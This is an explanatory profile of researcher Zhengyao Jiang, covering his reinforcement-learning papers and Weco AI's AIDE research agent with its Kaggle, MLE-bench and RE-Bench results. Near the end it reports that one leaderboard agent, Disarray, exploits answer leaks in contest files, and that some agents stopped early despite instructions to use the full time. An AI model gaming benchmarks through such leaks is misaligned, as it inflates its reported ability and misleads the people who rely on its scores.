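# Zhengyao Jiang: from reinforcement learning research at UCL to co-founding Weco AI

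## Who is Zhengyao Jiang, and what did he do before his doctorate?

Zhengyao Jiang is a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Weco AI, a company whose software agents write machine-learning code, run it, read the score and try again. In automated AI research, he is known mostly for AIDE, the company's open-source agent, and AIDE², a 2026 system in which one agent rewrites the code that controls another. AI Engineer's *Zhengyao Jiang*, a speaker profile from a 2026 conference, traces this work to his doctorate in reinforcement learning at University College London (UCL) and to two earlier papers, from 2017 and 2019.

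Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions by rewarding their results. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward, which is higher when the outcome is better. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action. In most modern work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the total reward. The agent ordinarily learns by trial and error, which is a problem when each trial wears out a robot or loses money. In offline RL, the agent learns its policy from recorded data, such as logs of earlier actions and their results, without acting in the environment during training.

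In tree search, a program starts from one option, creates several variations of it, scores them, and builds further on the most promising ones. Chess programs search over moves this way, and AIDE searches over versions of a computer program.

### Education

According to his own page, Jiang studied Information and Computation Science at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in Suzhou (2015–2017), Artificial Intelligence at the University of Liverpool (2017–2019), and then Computational Statistics and Machine Learning at UCL for a research master's degree (M.Res., 2019–2020). He began his doctorate at UCL in 2020. Zhengyong Jiang, who also works on reinforcement learning for portfolio management, at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool, is a different person.

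### The portfolio papers

Jiang's first paper, *Cryptocurrency Portfolio Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Liang, 2016), came out in December 2016, while he was still in Suzhou. He and Jinjun Liang, a member of the university's mathematics department, trained a neural network that took the recent prices of twelve assets and output how to split a fund among them, without first forecasting prices. Most deep-learning work on trading at the time tried to forecast prices, which is hard and still requires someone to write rules for turning forecasts into trades.

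In the main test it multiplied the fund by about 16 in 50 days, although an older algorithm, Passive Aggressive Mean Reversion, multiplied it by almost 22. The results also varied widely by chance. Eight training runs of one network, identical except for their random starting weights, ended with between 0.81 and 16.19 times the initial sum. The authors had also picked their best model using prices from after the test period, a flaw they pointed out themselves.

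The better-known version followed in mid-2017, with a fellow student, Dixing Xu, as an additional author. Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, stated the task as follows. Every 30 minutes the agent reallocates a fund among Bitcoin, which serves as cash, and the eleven other coins with the highest trading volume on the exchange Poloniex. It sees the closing, highest and lowest price of each coin over the last 50 periods, all divided by the latest closing price, and it also sees its own previous portfolio. Its action is a list of portfolio weights that sum to one. The reward for a period is the logarithmic return after commission:

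$$r_t = \ln(\mu_t \, \mathbf{y}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_{t-1}$ contains the weights at the start of the period, $\mathbf{y}_t$ contains the factor by which each price changed, and $\mu_t$ is the fraction of the fund left after trading fees.

Take a fund of 10 bitcoins with 2 in cash, 5 in coin A and 3 in coin B, so that the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Over half an hour A gains 4% and B loses 2%. The holdings are now worth 2, 5.2 and 2.94 bitcoins, or 10.14 together. The policy then outputs new weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the fund has to sell some of A and buy B, at a commission of 0.25% each way. It sells about 2.161 bitcoins' worth of A and pays 0.0054 in commission, then spends about 2.130 on B and pays another 0.0053. That leaves 10.129 bitcoins, which makes $\mu_t$ about 0.9989 and the reward ln(1.0129), or 0.0128. Without fees it would have been 0.0139. (There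 is a small circularity here, because the new weights apply to what remains after the fees, while the fees depend on how much changes hands. The paper solves for $\mu_t$ by repeated substitution and proves that this converges.)

The reward uses a logarithm because growth factors multiply from one period to the next while their logarithms add, so the agent that earns the highest average reward also ends with the most money. A fund that moved everything from one coin to another every half hour would lose about a fifth of its value to commission in a day. The 2016 network was trained on a reward that left out fees because its current holdings were not part of its input. The 2017 design stores each period's portfolio weights in a memory and feeds them back into the network.

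This is an easy RL problem in one respect, because the agent does not need to explore. The authors assume that its trades do not move prices, so the same price history can be used to score any sequence of allocations exactly. Training is then gradient ascent on a known function, which is closer to supervised learning than to the trial and error of a game-playing agent. The problem is also easier than most offline RL, where the logs record only the results of actions that were actually taken.

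The other main change was to the network's structure. The 2016 version processed all the coins together and learned which had done badly, then kept avoiding them even when they were rising. In the 2017 version, one small network scores each coin separately, using the same parameters for all, and a final step turns the scores into portfolio weights. The small network does not receive the coin's identity as input, so its scores depend only on recent prices. Jiang and colleagues tried three types: a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the price history; a basic recurrent network, which processes the prices in order and carries information forward; and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with an added mechanism for discarding stored information.

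They ran three back-tests (simulated trading on past prices) of about 50 days each. The table gives the fund's final value as a multiple of its starting value, both measured in Bitcoin.

| Strategy | Sept–Oct 2016 | Dec 2016–Jan 2017 | Mar–Apr 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 29.7 | 8.0 | 31.7 |
| Basic recurrent network | 13.3 | 4.6 | 47.1 |
| LSTM | 6.7 | 4.1 | 21.2 |
| Earlier network design | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
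| Best single coin | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Equal weights, rebalanced | 0.87 | 1.10 | 2.41 |

The abstract's claim of at least fourfold returns in 50 days is based on the lowest of the nine results for the new design. In the spring of 2017, the portfolios managed by the three networks each fell between 39% and 49% from a peak at some point. One of the rival strategies, Anticor, has exactly the same scores as equal weighting on every measure in every test, which suggests that it was not working as intended.

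These figures leave out the slippage and market impact that a real trader would face. The simulation fills every order at the last price and treats the fund as too small to affect the market. Both assumptions are hard to reconcile with returns this large. Ten bitcoins that grew thirtyfold three times in a row would become 270,000, and long before then the fund's own orders would set the price of the smaller coins. Jiang and colleagues named these two assumptions as the main weakness of the work.

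### PGPortfolio and later tests

Jiang put the code on GitHub in November 2017 under the name PGPortfolio. In March 2025, the project had 1,766 stars and 757 forks (copies that other users made), according to the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *PGPortfolio*, though its code had not changed since October 2021.

The README also reports an error in the second version of the paper. The test period was longer than stated, so it overlapped with the window used to measure trading volume and choose the coins. Coins that became popular during the test were therefore more likely to enter the portfolio, which is the bias that measuring volume beforehand was meant to prevent. The README does not estimate how much this added to the returns. An early copy of the README, in GitHub's *PGPortfolio*, warned that market impact and slippage could badly hurt a large fund, and the later text adds that markets may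 have become more efficient since 2017.

Other people's tests of the method have had mixed results. Li (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management*, a master's paper at the University of Waterloo for which Jiang gave advice, got even larger multiples on cryptocurrencies, between 52 and 59 times the starting value in about two months of 2017. On US stocks in late 2019, the same method gained 7.9%, only slightly more than the 7.0% from equal weighting, because the networks had learned to hold nearly equal weights.

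In *Comparing Normalization Methods for Portfolio Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Costa and Costa (2025) trained the network 50 times for each of three markets. With the original price scaling, it lost an average of 22% on cryptocurrencies in 2023 and 24% on New York stocks in 2020, and gained 48% on Brazilian stocks. They suspected the scaling, because dividing every price by the latest close removes information about whether a coin's price is high or low compared with its own history. When they instead divided each series by its historical maximum, the cryptocurrency result became a gain of 78%. These results count against the idea that the method works anywhere without adjustment, but they don't cleanly refute the 2017 figures, because they come from daily prices, a different set of coins and a calmer market.

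Other designs have had the same trouble. Velay, Doan and colleagues trained 320 agents on US stocks with four standard RL algorithms and found that most of the strategies degraded quickly in back-tests (*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning approaches to Online Portfolio Management*, 2023).

The paper's lasting contributions were its formulation and code. Costa and Costa describe the network as a common baseline in the field, *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) begins its discussion of RL for portfolio management with the paper, and a CoCalc notebook teaches the same network and training method.

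### Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

At Liverpool, Jiang turned to a different weakness of RL. A neural network policy is hard to read and often fails when the task changes slightly. He and Shan Luo, who worked in Liverpool's computer science department, replaced the network with first-order logic rules in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

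First-order logic describes objects and the relations between them. In a world of toy blocks, on(a, b) means that block a sits on block b. A rule can use variables, X and Y, that stand for any block, so a rule the agent learned with four blocks still applies when there are seven.

The difficulty is that a rule is either there or not, while modern training works by small adjustments. Jiang and Luo built on differentiable inductive logic programming, a method that Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette had published in 2018 for learning rules from labelled examples. It works roughly like this:

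1. An encoder, which the authors wrote by hand, turns the current state into a list of facts.
2. The system generates every candidate rule that fits a few templates and gives each a weight. The weights of rivals for the same slot sum to one.
3. It applies all the rules at once, several times over, and each possible conclusion receives a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. A decoder converts the confidence in each action, such as move(a, b), into the probability of taking it.

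Small changes in the weights produce small changes in these probabilities, so standard RL methods can train the whole system from rewards. The choice of decoder affected how readable the learned policies were. When the total confidence in all actions is below one, the decoder spreads the remainder evenly over every action, so the agent can act decisively only if some rule's weight is close to one. With plain rescaling, a slight lead over the alternatives would be enough, which in practice led to convoluted policies.

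For the task of stacking scattered blocks into one column, the agent invented four helper concepts and ended with this rule, at a weight of 0.903:

move(X, Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y)

Tracing the definitions back through the helpers shows that pred3 picks out the top block of a column at least two blocks high, and pred4 picks out a block on the floor with nothing on it. So the policy is to take a loose block from the floor and put it on the existing column. A reader can also see that the policy doesn't cover the position where training on this task starts, with every block on the floor. There is no column to build on, so the agent moves at random until it makes one.

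The experiments covered three block tasks (stacking, unstacking, and placing one given block on another) and cliff-walking, in which the agent crosses a small grid without stepping off an edge. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.02 for each step before that. Jiang and Luo trained on one starting position, then changed the arrangement or enlarged the problem without retraining, and compared the rules with a small neural network. When unstacking four blocks, the rules scored 0.937 and the network 0.940. With seven blocks, the rules scored 0.868, close to the best possible 0.880, but the network scored −0.980, which means that it never finished.

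The gap is real, but the comparison somewhat favours the rules. The network had trained from only one starting position, and its inputs for the fifth, sixth and seventh blocks had always been empty, so it could not learn what they meant. The network also did better than the rules from all three new starting points on a windy version of cliff-walking, where the agent has a 10% chance of drifting downwards at each step. The rules did better on the larger grids, though their scores were well short of the best possible. All of these are toy problems in which a person has already supplied the right vocabulary, and extracting facts like on(a, b) from a camera image was left for future work.

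*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes logic-based policies with the same encoder and decoder as Jiang's paper. Jiang's paper extended Grefenstette's method, and its acknowledgements thank Tim Rocktäschel, another researcher in the area, for discussions. Grefenstette and Rocktäschel later supervised Jiang's doctorate at UCL.

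## What did he work on at UCL?

Jiang did his doctorate in the UCL DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge) Lab, a reinforcement learning group at the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence. His supervisors, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, lead the lab with Jack Parker-Holder and Roberta Raileanu. The group studies environments where an agent keeps meeting new situations but gets no reliable reward, so it often has to set its own practice tasks or draw on outside knowledge.

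He studied how to make RL work when the agent can make only a few trials in its environment. The best-known successes of RL, in board games and video games, relied on simulators that let an agent play an enormous number of rounds, but most real tasks are hard to simulate.

The UCL DARK Lab lists Jiang as a past PhD student (2020–2024), and AI Engineer says he completed his doctoral research. Jiang still describes himself as a PhD student on his own page, where the newest papers are from 2023. None of these sources gives a thesis title or degree date.

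### Getting more from each trial

Jiang's first doctoral paper, *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021), was still close to the logic rules of his Liverpool work. Jiang, the first author, and his colleagues studied games played on a grid of cells. In a convolutional network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring cells, so a signal from one corner of a 10-by-10 board needs nine layers to reach the opposite corner. Jiang and colleagues turned the grid into a graph in which every cell is a node and short rules decide which nodes to connect. Eight of the rules link a cell to its immediate neighbours, which reproduces a convolutional filter. Others link distant cells. For example, right(a, b) holds whenever a lies anywhere to the right of b. The network learns one set of weights for each relation.

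They tested this on eight tasks, including five miniature Atari games (the MinAtar collection) and LavaCrossing, where the agent has to find the gaps in rivers of lava. On LavaCrossing, they trained with two rivers and tested with one and three. The graph network generalized better than both a convolutional network and Neural Logic Machines, another method for reasoning about relations. They left Jiang's own 2019 method out of the comparison because it scaled poorly and was hard to train on complex problems. For one game whose rules change every round, the group added the current rules to the same graph as extra nodes and links, without altering the network. As in 2019, a person had to write the relations by hand.

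The next paper, *Graph Backup* (2021), dealt directly with scarce trials by changing how an agent learns from its stored runs. Jiang was again first author, working with Zhang and colleagues, and presented the work as a workshop paper at the NeurIPS conference. The agent's network estimates the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward to expect afterwards. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, for every step of delay. Training moves each estimate towards a target. In the standard method, the deep Q-network (DQN), the target is the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. That estimate comes from a frozen copy of the network, which Jiang and colleagues refreshed every 8,000 steps, so a reward at the end of a run takes a long time to affect the values at its start. Multi-step methods speed this up by counting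 several later steps of the same run, but they treat every run as separate.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and all the network's estimates start at zero. One recorded run goes from state A through C to D, then earns a reward of 1. Another goes from B through C to E and ends with no reward. In the first run, D is worth 1, C is worth 0.9 and A is worth 0.81. A multi-step method gives B a target of 0, because B's run earned no reward. Graph Backup merges the two visits to C into one node. The better action at C leads to D, so C is worth 0.9 no matter which run reached it, and B is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The agent never went from B to D, but it could have, because what happens after C depends only on C and the action taken there.

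The method also evens out luck. If both runs had taken the same action at C, and chance had sent one to D and the other to E, that action would be worth the average, 0.45, and both A and B would be worth 0.405. In general, the target for action a in state s is

$$G_s^a = \sum_{(r,\,s')} \frac{f(s,a,r,s')}{c(s,a)} \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} G_{s'}^{a'} \right)$$

where f counts how often the agent saw that outcome and c counts how often it tried the action. For an action it has never tried, the frozen network supplies the value.

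Following every link can take a lot of computation, and it never ends if the graph contains loops. One version, GB-limited, therefore stops after five steps and samples a limited number of links. Another, GB-Q, goes over the stored transitions repeatedly until the values settle. On five small MiniGrid maze tasks, with 100,000 steps of experience, DQN with one-step or multi-step targets solved only the empty room. Both versions of Graph Backup also solved the four harder tasks. These tasks suited the method because each run kept the same map and the recorded paths crossed often. On MinAtar, which has more randomness, GB-limited still beat the one-step and multi-step targets (p = 0.0002 and p = 0.003). GB-Q did worse than GB-limited there, probably because taking the best option at every node lets over-optimistic estimates spread.

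The main limitation is that two runs cross only if they contain exactly the same state, which is rare when observations are detailed. *Graph Backup*, an expanded version from May 2022, still reported gains on Atari100K, a set of full Atari games limited to about two hours of play.

*Topological Experience Replay for Fast Q-Learning*, from about the same time as Jiang's paper, also arranged experience as a graph and updated values backwards from the final states. Two papers from 2026 use similar ideas, though Jiang's paper may not have influenced them. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* merges identical states across runs to work out which actions deserve credit. *StructRL* keeps DQN's usual targets and uses the graph only to suggest actions, which raised success on all three of its main MiniGrid tasks.

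### Rewards from a single demonstration

Offline RL avoids new trials, but someone normally has to supply a reward for every recorded step. In *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023), Yicheng Luo, Jiang and colleagues instead worked out the rewards from one good demonstration. Luo was the first author and Jiang the second, and the ICLR conference selected the paper as a spotlight.

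Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another with the least total work, counted here as weight times distance. The piles are the states in a recorded run and the states in the expert's run, and each state in a run has an equal share of the weight. The method finds the matching that takes the least work, and the reward for a recorded state is minus the work of moving its share. Suppose the states are points on a line, with the expert at 0 and 1 and the recorded run at 0 and 5. The best plan matches 0 with 0 and 5 with 1. The first recorded state gets a reward of 0, and the second, which moves half the weight a distance of 4, gets −2. The real version measures the angle between state vectors instead of the distance between points, and rescales the rewards afterwards. An ordinary offline RL algorithm can then learn from the labelled data.

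Luo and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a public collection of offline RL data from tasks that include simulated walking robots, mazes and a robotic hand. Policies learned with one demonstration consistently performed as well as those trained on the true rewards. Labelling a million steps took about a minute, and the training that followed took about 20 minutes. The experiments did use the true rewards in one place, to pick the best recorded episode as the demonstration. In practice, a person would have to provide the demonstration.

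*Align Your Intents* (2024), a later method for offline imitation by optimal transport, cites the paper. By October 2026, a survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, had covered work combining the two fields.

### Planning with compressed actions

An agent can also need fewer trials if it learns a model that predicts what its actions will do, then tries out plans inside the model. Planning this way becomes difficult when each action has many parts. The robotic hand in D4RL has 24 degrees of freedom, so a plan for the next 24 steps consists of 576 numbers. Searching over that many numbers is slow, and it tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

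Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, replaced the 576 numbers with eight codes. Jiang was the first author, and ICLR published the paper in 2023. Their system, the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP), learns from recorded data in three parts:

1. An encoder reads a stretch of states, actions and rewards, together with the total reward still to come at each step. It produces one vector for every three steps and replaces that vector with the nearest of 512 vectors in a learned codebook. The position in the codebook is the code.
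2. A decoder receives the current state and the codes, and reconstructs the whole stretch, including the rewards.
3. Another network, the prior, learns how likely each code is, given the current state and the codes before it.

The encoder and decoder form a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a design that earlier researchers developed to compress data into discrete codes. TAP differs by giving the decoder the current state, so the same code can stand for different movements in different situations. This is why 512 codes are enough. When Jiang and colleagues removed the state from the decoder's input, performance collapsed.

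To choose an action, TAP searches over codes. Even five codes, enough for 15 steps, allow about 35 trillion combinations, so it uses beam search, a form of tree search. With a typical setting, TAP keeps the 64 best partial plans, samples four possible next codes for each, scores the resulting 256 plans and keeps the best 64 again. At the end it decodes the winning plan and carries out only the first action. The score of a plan with M codes over T steps is

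$$g = \sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^T \hat R_T + \alpha \ln \min\left(p(z_1, \dots, z_M \mid s_1),\ \beta^M\right)$$

The first two terms are the predicted rewards during the plan and the predicted reward after it. The last term penalizes plans unlike anything in the data. With β = 0.05 and five codes, the threshold is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Every plan more likely than that gets the same last term, so only the predicted reward affects their ranking. Below the threshold, the score falls quickly because Jiang and colleagues set α higher than the largest possible return. A plan about 2.7 times less likely than the threshold loses more than any reward could offset.

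Both parts of the score were necessary. On simulated walking tasks, performance fell by 30.2% when predicted reward dominated and by 20.2% when the planner chose the most likely plan. It fell by 37.9% when the search drew codes uniformly at random instead of from the prior. Looking further ahead mattered less, as performance fell by only 12.9% when each plan was a single code covering three steps. This may be because walking gives frequent rewards and needs little foresight.

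The main comparison was with the Trajectory Transformer, a 2021 planner by three researchers, including Michael Janner, who also co-wrote the TAP paper. It uses a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and treats every number in every state and action as a separate token. For one of the hand tasks, that means 71 tokens per step, where TAP's encoder and decoder use one. The computation a Transformer needs grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. On the same computer, the Trajectory Transformer took 1.5 seconds per decision on the simplest walking robot and 32 seconds on the hand, while TAP took no more than 0.05 seconds on either, fast enough for a real robot making 20 decisions a second.

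The table gives average D4RL scores, where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, and CQL and IQL are offline RL methods that do not plan.

| Method | Walking robots | Robotic hand, no expert data | Robotic hand, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 60.4 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| CQL | 83.2 | 11.7 | 40.3 |
| IQL | 84.1 | 14.8 | – |
| Trajectory Transformer | 82.2 | 6.1 | 20.1 |
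| TAP | 82.5 | 19.6 | 51.9 |

TAP did about as well as the other methods on the walking robots, whose actions have few dimensions. It did better than them on the hand, as one would expect if the compression helps most when there are many dimensions. The average slightly overstates this advantage, though. Without expert data, about 85% of TAP's total on the hand comes from one task, turning a pen, and every method scored close to zero on hammering and on moving a ball.

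The TAP paper acknowledges two limitations. Unlike an ordinary model, TAP can't easily predict the result of a specific sequence of raw actions. It also doesn't separate the agent's choices from chance. In a game with a coin toss, a code could come to mean "the coin lands heads", and the planner would select it as if it were a move. The test environments were deterministic, so the results don't show how much this matters.

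### A planner for humanoid control

TAP had to be trained separately for each task because its predictions included the task's rewards. *H-GAP* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) removed the rewards and trained one model for many tasks. Jiang and Yingchen Xu, another doctoral student in the group, were equal first authors, and ICLR accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2024.

H-GAP (Humanoid Generalist Autoencoding Planner) controls a simulated human body with 56 degrees of freedom. Its training data came from MoCapAct, a dataset in which simulated bodies imitate 3.5 hours of recorded human movement, from walking to cartwheels. The imitations total 67 million steps, more than 1,000 times the data TAP used for one task. H-GAP learns codes for sequences of states and actions much as TAP does. To make the body run or turn, a user writes a reward function, and H-GAP samples many possible movements, scores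 them and begins the best one, without further training.

Jiang and colleagues compared H-GAP with offline RL methods, including TAP, that they trained separately for each task. On all six tasks, H-GAP did better than these methods or about as well as them. It scored 97.5 on moving as fast as possible, where the best of the other methods, TAP, scored 65.5. On rotating, it scored 103.3 and the best of the others scored 60.2. Some tasks were hard for the separately trained methods because few of the recorded movements went backwards or sideways.

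H-GAP also did better than MPPI, a standard planner that tries random variations of its actions, even though MPPI could test its plans in the actual simulator. MPPI scored 36.7 on speed, and 55.1 after the researchers matched the average and spread of its random actions to those in the dataset. Knowing which movements a human body is likely to make was therefore more useful than having a perfect model of the simulator.

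Larger H-GAP models imitated the recorded movements more accurately but did not reliably do better on new tasks. Their samples were less varied, so the planner had fewer distinct movements to choose from. Training on more data, and on more varied data, helped.

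## How did he come to found Weco AI, and what does its agent do?

Jiang and Yuxiang Wu incorporated Weco AI in 2023, while Jiang was still a doctoral student. Wu is its chief technology officer, according to AI Engineer's 2026 company profile. In July 2025 they announced $8 million in seed (early-stage) funding, led by the venture capital firm Golden Ventures.

The company's main agent is AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration. Weco released it as open-source software in April 2024 and described it fully in the paper *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). Jiang, Wu and Dominik Schmidt, who worked at Weco at the time, contributed equally to the paper. Another author, Dixing Xu, is probably the fellow student who worked on the 2017 portfolio paper, since the names match.

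According to AI Engineer, Jiang and Wu applied the ideas behind Jiang's planning work to automated research. His latent-action planner and AIDE both search a tree of options and extend the promising ones, and both deal with slow trials, since training a model can take hours. But the connection is fairly loose, as the AIDE paper cites none of his doctoral papers and sets aside the usual RL description of the problem.

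### Research agents and harnesses

Much of machine-learning engineering is trial and error. An engineer picks a type of model, trains it, looks at the score, changes something and trains again. Older tools, called AutoML, automate part of this by searching a set of models and settings that a person defined in advance. A language model can write code, so a search that uses one can try any approach the model can program.

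Agents like Weco's are generally called research agents. The language model inside one only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness (or, in many papers, the scaffold), runs the code, stores the results, selects which version to work on next and sets what goes into each prompt. AIDE is a harness that works with language models from different companies.

A common kind of harness adds every action and result to the prompt and lets the language model decide what to do next. This matches a standard RL formulation, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent bases each choice on everything it has observed. But the prompt keeps growing until it no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

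Jiang and colleagues treated the task as an optimization problem instead:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible scripts, $h(s)$ is the score that script $s$ gets when it runs, and $s^*$ is the script with the highest score. They assume $h$ is stateless, meaning a script's score doesn't depend on the steps that led to it. AIDE can therefore compare any two scripts directly and return to an old one at any time. The assumption is only approximately true, because training involves chance, so the same script can score slightly differently on a second run.

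### How AIDE searches

AIDE stores its scripts in a tree. Each node is one script with its score, and each branch connects a script to a revised version of it. One step of the search works like this:

1. A fixed rule chooses a script to work on, or calls for a new one.
2. The language model receives that script, a short summary of earlier attempts and a few facts about the data, such as the number of rows and the column names. It writes a new script.
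3. The harness runs the new script and adds it to the tree with its score or error message.

When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the script with the best score.

The rule allows three operations. AIDE drafts new scripts until it has a set number. After that, if a script has crashed and has repair attempts left, AIDE debugs it by giving the language model the error log and asking for a fix that keeps the overall approach. Otherwise, it improves a working script, usually the best one, by asking for exactly one change, so that any difference in the score shows what that change did. The paper calls this rule a search policy, but unlike the policies in Jiang's RL work, it involves no training.

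Suppose the task is to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, and AIDE starts with two drafts. The scores below are invented.

| Node | Made from | Operation | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Draft | Simple linear model | 0.78 |
| 2 | – | Draft | Decision trees, but the script crashes on a column of text | – |
| 3 | 2 | Debug | Converts the text to numbers | 0.83 |
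| 4 | 3 | Improve | Adds the number of days since the last purchase | 0.86 |
| 5 | 4 | Improve | Makes the trees deeper | 0.85 |

The sixth script would start from node 4, because node 5 did worse. Node 5 is still useful, because the summary given to the language model records that deeper trees lowered the accuracy. The summary includes scores, settings and debugging hints but not the full logs, so the prompt stays short even after hundreds of attempts.

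The example also shows the rule's main weakness. The linear model at node 1 might have reached 0.90 with the extra column, but AIDE would probably never test that, because it keeps working on the best-scoring script. This kind of search is called greedy, and it can get stuck on a decent solution when a better one scores worse at first.

### Weco's own tests

Weco first tested AIDE on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. In February 2024 the team ran it with GPT-4 Turbo on 16 contests that used tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) and submitted the results to Kaggle by hand. On average, AIDE beat 51.4% of the human entrants. H2O AutoML, a conventional tool, beat 35.3%, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, beat 32.3%. A person using ChatGPT beat 41.2%.

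These comparisons favour AIDE somewhat. H2O had only ten minutes to search in each contest, and the person with ChatGPT stopped at the first valid submission, while AIDE was built to keep revising. Eleven of the 16 contests also came from Kaggle's playground series, which is mainly for practice. AIDE's results varied a lot between contests, from beating 13% of entrants to 92% in one about bicycle rentals.

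On Weco's full set of 63 contests, some of which involved images or time series, AIDE beat an estimated 48.2% of entrants. The team estimated this by holding back part of the training data as a test set and comparing AIDE's score with Kaggle's leaderboard, so the figure is less exact than the result of a real submission. The language model may also have seen solutions to these contests during training. Jiang and colleagues found no significant relation between AIDE's performance and how recent a contest was, but they acknowledged that only live contests could rule this out.

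The runs were cheap. Most cost less than $1.50 in language-model fees, and the most expensive cost about $2.50.

### OpenAI's test

The best-known independent test is OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), released in October 2024. It gave each agent up to 24 hours and one graphics chip (GPU) for each of 75 Kaggle contests, and mainly measured how often the agent's result would have earned a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a contest with at least 1,000 teams, or the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. Earning a medal is much harder than beating the median entrant, which explains why the percentages are lower than Weco's.

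| Harness | Language model | Valid submission | Above human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The three rows with GPT-4o show how much the harness matters. With the same language model, AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands and about ten times as many as MLAB. AIDE was designed for this kind of contest, while the other two are general-purpose harnesses. They also tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the language model until time ran out or the tree had 500 nodes. Some of its advantage therefore came from running longer, which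 a much simpler loop could also do.

The language model mattered about as much as the harness, since replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview nearly doubled AIDE's medals. With six tries at each contest, GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of them, about the same as o1-preview with one try. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours helped less, raising its rate to 11.8%.

More hardware made little difference to AIDE's results. With GPT-4o, it won medals in 9.1% of contests with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the differences are within the margin of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, AIDE never tried to use the second GPU. None of the agents planned well around their limits, and some runs ended early because the agent's own code overloaded the machine.

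Jiang and colleagues also compared o1-preview with and without AIDE on the 22 easiest contests. The medal rate was 7.6% without AIDE and 36.4% with it.

### Research tasks

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on research tasks. The tasks include fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 to answer questions and speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. METR tested AIDE independently, and Jiang and colleagues summarize the results in their paper.

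By their account, AIDE with o1-preview scored higher on average than the human experts across seven tasks when the limit was six hours. It writes and tests code much faster than a person, so it got through more attempts. With more time, the experts caught up. On the kernel task, AIDE's solution was better than those of all nine experts, who had up to 64 hours.

AIDE did worse on tasks with a lot of existing code, or where one improvement required several steps in a row. When the task was to build an agent for programming contests in the Rust language, it kept making small repairs to the same solution without finding a new approach. Jiang and colleagues say AIDE lost its early lead because of its greedy search rule. That is plausible, but these results can't separate the effect of the rule from the limits of o1-preview.

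### Where MLE-bench stands now

Other agents now score far higher than AIDE. AIDE with o1-preview has 17.1%, after a small recalculation, on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository, whose latest entries date from February 2026. The highest score there is 77.8%, from an agent called Disarray. In August, *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported an average of 70.2% over three 24-hour runs, and in November, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported 76.0%, or 57 medals in 75 contests, from a single run with 48 hours per contest.

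Both better language models and better harnesses contributed to this rise. R&D-Agent, another harness on the leaderboard, scored 22.4% with o1-preview and 35.1% with GPT-5, even though the later run had half as much time. Four entries that used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in different harnesses scored between 38.7% and 59.6%. Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describes agents that ran 1,097 experiments on a large search system in industry, and considers the design of the loop around the language model as critical as the model itself.

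The top scores are less reliable because, in four of the contests, the files that agents receive leak information about the correct answers. In one, about requests for free pizza, a single column gives away the outcome. Disarray's developers acknowledge that it uses such leaks, and the best entries without that warning scored 61.3%. But the four contests are about 5% of the total, so Disarray would still have scored about 72% if it had failed all of them.

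Medals are also a crude measure, because a narrow bronze counts as much as first place. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored runs from eight benchmarks and found that pass/fail grading hides real differences between the strongest systems. On one of them, ALE-Bench, the top ten systems have different contest scores but tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. Jiang and colleagues had made a similar objection to medals in the AIDE paper, so they reported the percentage of entrants beaten.

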